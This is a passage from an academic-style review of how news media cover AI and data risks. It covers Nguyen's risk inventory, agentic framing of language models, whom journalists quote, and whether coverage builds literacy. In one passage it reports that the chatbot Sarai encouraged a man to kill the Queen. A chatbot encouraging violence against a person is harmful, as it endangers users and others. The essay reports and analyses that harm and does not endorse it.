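Existential risk here includes human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 AI articles retrieved. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent of articles that mentioned negative impacts, and least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent).

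Paganoni and Becerra give more weight to this theme. They trace six narratives in their English and Spanish articles: AI versus humans, the popularisation of AI, technology as business, surveillance, data politics, and the datafied society. In the first, writers compare AI with human intelligence or warn that it could wipe out humanity. Paganoni and Becerra argue that the focus on extinction draws attention away from AI's present military uses. According to them, reporting on big data was mostly about companies and governments watching people, while reporting on AI adds the fear that it will fabricate reality, for example by cloning a politician's voice.

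Their surveillance narrative, which they say closely matches Nguyen's data risks, also includes cybercrime and misinformation. These risks are hard to separate. For example, a fraudster can take a recording of a woman from social media, clone her voice and ask her parents for money, which combines a privacy violation, deception and theft.

Nguyen's categories therefore still describe much of the coverage, but they leave out many harms that arise when people use a chatbot or lose work to AI. One case in the newer data is Sarai, a chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen of England. It did not spy on him or steal from him, and bias and misinformation do not seem to describe the harm either. Nguyen could add categories, since he says researchers should keep revising the inventory. He might also have to widen his definition of a data risk, which centres on collecting data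 and automating decisions.

The newer coverage also complicates Nguyen's claim that the news treats bias as a minority concern. Allaham and colleagues compared 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones, but the victims were often different. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Right-leaning outlets complained that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour. Nguyen's sample has no conservative outlet, so he was unlikely to find the second kind of story. Privacy and security was the only one of the seven risk categories whose share did not differ significantly between the six countries.

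### Language models as actors

In the articles Nguyen read closely, the culprits were mostly people and organisations, such as careless developers, hackers and platform companies. Language models make it easier to describe the technology itself as acting. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined how often journalists do this. They collected 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets, and identified 1,631 that centred on language models. They then used software to find the 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject, and coded these by hand.

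Of the articles centred on language models, 45.5 per cent presented the model as an agent, for instance as something that writes or decides. Only 8.8 per cent presented it as having a mind, as a writer might by saying that ChatGPT "knows" or "wants" something, and none attributed feelings to it. The New York Times was among the outlets that described models as having minds more often than expected. Differences between world regions were not significant.

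Such language can hide who is responsible. "ChatGPT gave a patient dangerous advice" leaves out the company that released the product, while "OpenAI released a chatbot that gives dangerous advice" names it. This matters for Nguyen's view that data risks are man-made, because the first sentence leaves readers with only a machine to hold accountable.

But journalists also use it as ordinary shorthand, and sometimes to attack the technology. Nguyen and Wischnewski found writers calling chatbots "bullshitters", which attributes a kind of mind to them without flattering them or their makers. Writers explicitly denied that a model is an agent in only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a model as subject. However, a writer can hold a company responsible without such a denial, by naming the company in the next sentence. The percentages also cover stories about language models that involve no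 harm, so they do not show how often journalists blame a model for harm that its makers could have prevented.

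## Who is quoted, and what coverage does for debate on regulation

Nguyen writes that it matters "who gets to speak" about a technology, but in his 2023 study he did not count whom journalists quote. His data therefore cannot show whether readers hear about data risks from company managers, scientists or the people harmed. Other researchers have counted the writers and sources of articles across AI coverage in general, but not separately for each of the four risks.

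### The writers

In the companion study of the same four outlets, 1,098 writers produced 3,098 AI articles, an average of fewer than three each, but a few specialists wrote far more. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 for Wired and The New York Times, about 6 per cent of the total. Tom Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo were also prolific. The Guardian spread the work more evenly, and few of its writers produced more than 20 articles. Men clearly outnumbered women among the writers.

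Several people wrote for more than one of the three American outlets, while only a handful wrote for both The Guardian and an American one. The American outlets are therefore less independent of each other than they look. If Wired and The New York Times cover the same risks, one reason may be that the same person reported on AI for both. Specialists have had time to learn which claims about AI are exaggerated, but they may also keep using the same sources, and bylines don't identify those sources.

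### The people they quote

The 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded by hand show whom reporters quoted. The table gives the number of articles that cite each kind of source, and how many of those present AI mainly as a benefit or mainly as a cost. One article can cite several kinds of source.

| Source | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 51.0% | 30.3% |
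| Expert outside companies | 134 | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 14.3% | 62.9% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Activist | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Three quarters of the articles cite somebody from a company. Fewer than 4 per cent cite an activist, and of these, seven are critical and one is favourable.

Experts who work outside companies may still have a stake in the technology they discuss. A university researcher, for example, may be describing a system she built and hopes to get funding for. Vicsek and colleagues therefore also sorted the articles by whether the people cited were invested in the product under discussion, for instance as its developers or sellers. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of the 52 articles that cited only invested people, 46 per cent of the 115 that cited both invested people and other sources, and only 12 per cent of the 41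 that cited no invested person.

Vicsek and colleagues write that the position of the sources "significantly influenced the framing", but their numbers don't establish that companies talk journalists into favourable coverage. The event being covered could explain both the choice of source and the tone, since a reporter will naturally call the company about a successful product launch and a lawyer or politician about a wrongful arrest. A journalist who already thinks a product is dangerous may also go looking for critics. Some of the 41 articles cite nobody, and a columnist can attack AI without quoting anyone.

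The choice of newspaper could matter too. The Wall Street Journal presented AI mainly as a benefit in 58 per cent of its articles, compared with 38 per cent at The New York Times and 29 per cent at The Washington Post. If the Journal relies more on invested sources, some of the apparent effect of sources is a difference between newspapers. But this is unlikely to explain all of it. If tone depended only on the newspaper, the share of favourable articles in any group should be between 29 and 58 per cent, and the observed shares of 71 and 12 per cent are outside that range. Separating the effect of sources from that of events would require comparing articles about the same event that quote different people.

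Journalists can also disagree with the only people they quote. Of the articles that cited only invested people, 21 per cent still focused mainly on drawbacks, with 38 per cent doing so in The New York Times but only 7 per cent in The Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read these articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own criticism.

### Who speaks, and who is responsible

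Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, counted individual interpretations of AI instead of whole articles, and recorded who was speaking in each. Their coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, both quality papers and tabloids. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent.

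Zai and colleagues also tried to identify the speakers with software, and this time politicians came first with 32.8 per cent. But the software counted people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, so a sentence about a president visiting a chip factory would count even if the president expressed no opinion on AI. The human coders' figures are much better evidence of who gets to speak.

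The two studies seem to disagree about politicians, but both could be correct. In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, most articles that cite politicians focus mainly on AI's drawbacks. In the articles that Zai and colleagues read, politicians mostly described AI as progress or as good for the economy. A minister may defend AI in an article that is otherwise critical of it, so an article's tone is a poor guide to what its sources said. The samples also differ, and politicians are a small group in both.

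Ethics and morality was the rarest of the six kinds of interpretation that Zai and colleagues distinguished. This is consistent with Nguyen's finding that almost half of articles mention a data risk, because Zai and colleagues counted worries about privacy and misuse as a negative view of progress, not as ethics. They found the most criticism among interest groups, citizens and non-scientist experts. News articles seldom quote these people, and it would be useful to know whether they raise different risks than business people and scientists do.

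In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that coverage of generative AI in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for causing and solving ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. This is more helpful to a debate on regulation than blaming careless users, who could only be told to take more care. But readers who learn that society must deal with deepfakes still need to know whether the software company, the platform or the legislature should act next.

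### Nguyen's argument for the value of news

Nguyen believes that news about data risks can help to bring them under democratic control. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. People without technical training depend partly on the news to understand systems that they cannot see into.
2. Good articles explain concrete harms and what people can do about them.
3. Readers of such articles gain critical data literacy, meaning that they understand how data and algorithms affect people and can form a critical opinion.
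4. A public with this literacy makes data risks a matter for politics and eventually for regulation.

The claim about dependence is the easiest to accept. Apps hide their algorithms behind a polished interface, and critics accuse companies and governments of concealing their data practices on purpose. A woman rejected by hiring software sees only her own result. To notice that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, she would need to know what happened to hundreds of other applicants. A journalist who obtains the records can find that pattern and report it.

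Nguyen accepts that people also learn from school and from their own experience, and he calls news media only one factor in building literacy. People probably depend on the news more to learn about biased algorithms, which almost nobody can discover alone, than about online tracking, which anybody can notice when they see an advertisement for the shoes they looked at yesterday.

### Two useful kinds of article

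Nguyen considers two kinds of article the most useful for readers. One explains data practices as a political issue and describes how regulation could reduce the risks. His examples are "Data will change the world, and we must get its governance right" (The Guardian, 2017) and "Privacy Isn't a Right You Can Click Away" (Wired, 2018). The other kind tells readers how to protect themselves, for instance with better passwords or different phone settings.

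Advice on self-protection goes out of date quickly. Instructions from 2018 for switching off location tracking may refer to a menu that no longer exists. Nguyen therefore thinks such articles work only as part of continuous coverage, in which journalists keep readers informed about changes to products. Advice also risks becoming a recommendation to buy something. He cites "The Lightning YubiKey Is Here to Kill Passwords on Your iPhone" (Wired, 2018), an article about a commercial device.

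Nguyen acknowledges that much of the coverage does not inform readers well. Some articles mention a keyword such as "surveillance" without explaining why it matters or to whom, and others reflect hype or hysteria, such as "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" (Wired, 2018). He concludes that the growing number of mentions of data risks does not mean that journalists have explained the problems well enough for non-experts, who also need information from schools and from the organisations that use data.

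This reply is fair, but it changes the claim from what news does to what news could do. Nguyen did not count the two useful kinds in his close reading, so it is unclear how often readers come across either.

### What reading changes

Nguyen studied texts, not readers, so he has no direct evidence that anybody became more literate. He acknowledges that some people will read critical news without becoming more critical, and he calls for research on what lay audiences think. More recent experiments partly address this gap.

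In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States about AI before and after they read a set of articles. They asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society overall. The views of the 97 people who read articles warning of catastrophic risks changed substantially.

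The other 718 read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues gave half of these readers a version with human-like wording. That version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, similarly found that human-like wording in a news story did not change how much of a mind 529 people ascribed to language models.

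These results make it less likely that writing about AI as an agent misleads readers on its own, at least after a single article. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of such language might have an effect. A more thorough change in presentation can also affect how people see AI. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that people credited language models with more mental capacities after watching a short video that presented them as companions.

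The result about the warning articles is the most relevant for Nguyen, because it shows that reading can change opinions about AI within an hour. But it does not show that readers gain critical data literacy. A reader can finish an article more frightened of AI and still not know which systems affect her or who could restrict them. The participants were also unusually attentive. They received $16.50 each, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

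A better test of Nguyen's claim would compare the kind of article he considers useful with the kind that only mentions keywords. Researchers could give one group an article that mentions police cameras and "surveillance" in passing, and another group an article that explains who stores the images and which officials can remove the cameras. A month later, they could ask both groups what a resident who objects to the cameras should do. If the second group did no better, the claim that good coverage builds literacy would be hard to defend.

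### Cambridge Analytica and the step to politics

Nguyen's main example of news with political consequences is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data. He dates it to 2017, although the reports that made it famous appeared in March 2018. Extensive coverage put privacy and manipulation on the public agenda, and Congress invited Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain the company's data practices. Journalists criticised Facebook and commented on how regulators responded.

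The example supports a link between news and political attention, but not the claim that literacy connects them. Nguyen himself describes the politicians who questioned Zuckerberg as mostly illiterate about data and digital media, and he offers no evidence that voters understood the matter better. Congress may simply have reacted to headlines about a famous company. Vicsek and colleagues point out that coverage in elite newspapers can enter into decision-makers' reasoning. This can happen even if most of the public never reads the coverage.

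Literacy could still influence what politicians do next. Alarmed people can demand action, but they need some understanding to tell whether a proposed law, such as one requiring more accurate facial recognition, would remove the harm they fear. This supports Nguyen's argument better than the scandal does.

Nguyen also concedes that many people affected by data and automation have no interest in critical news about them. This is a serious problem for articles on self-protection, which help only their readers. It is less serious for articles on governance, because a law against discriminatory hiring software also protects applicants who don't read such articles. However, if mainly well-off people read about data risks, politicians may hear more about smartphone tracking than about software that decides who gets welfare payments.

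In 2023 Nguyen wrote that data risks had "not (yet)" become prominent in political campaigning. Members of the US Congress have since proposed several bills on AI, and many Americans have told pollsters they are worried about the technology.

### Training, disclosure and accountability

Nguyen's proposals begin with journalists, who need critical data literacy before they can pass it on. He cites research suggesting that individual technology reporters are well equipped, but considers it an open question whether the whole profession is. The companion study gives a reason to worry about reporters on other beats, since AI now comes up in sport, finance and culture, where they may never have covered it. For example, a sports reporter writing about a football club that tracks its players' sleep should recognise a privacy story. The training would not need to be very technical, since the aim is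 to explain how a system affects people.

Vicsek and colleagues recommend more varied sources, including civil society, policymakers and critical scholars. Zai and colleagues add that journalists could raise ethical questions themselves. Training for this may matter more than varied sources, given how much of the interpretation in their sample came from journalists.

Nguyen also wants every organisation that handles data to tell people, in language they can understand, which data risks apply to its products, who is most likely to be harmed and what it is doing to reduce the risks. An employer that uses hiring software might have to disclose that the software could disadvantage older applicants and explain how it checks for this. Nguyen wants regulators to consider how to hold organisations accountable for providing this information, but does not specify a law or penalty.

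The proposal's weakness is that it relies on organisations to describe their own faults. They have a strong incentive to mention small risks and leave out embarrassing ones, and users may click past the statement as they do with cookie notices. Nguyen expects openness to increase trust, but an honest statement about a bad product ought to reduce it.

Such statements would be more useful if journalists checked them. If the law had required the Dutch health services to state publicly how they monitored access to Covid test records, then before the data went on sale a reporter could have asked the employees who knew of the weaknesses whether the statement was true.
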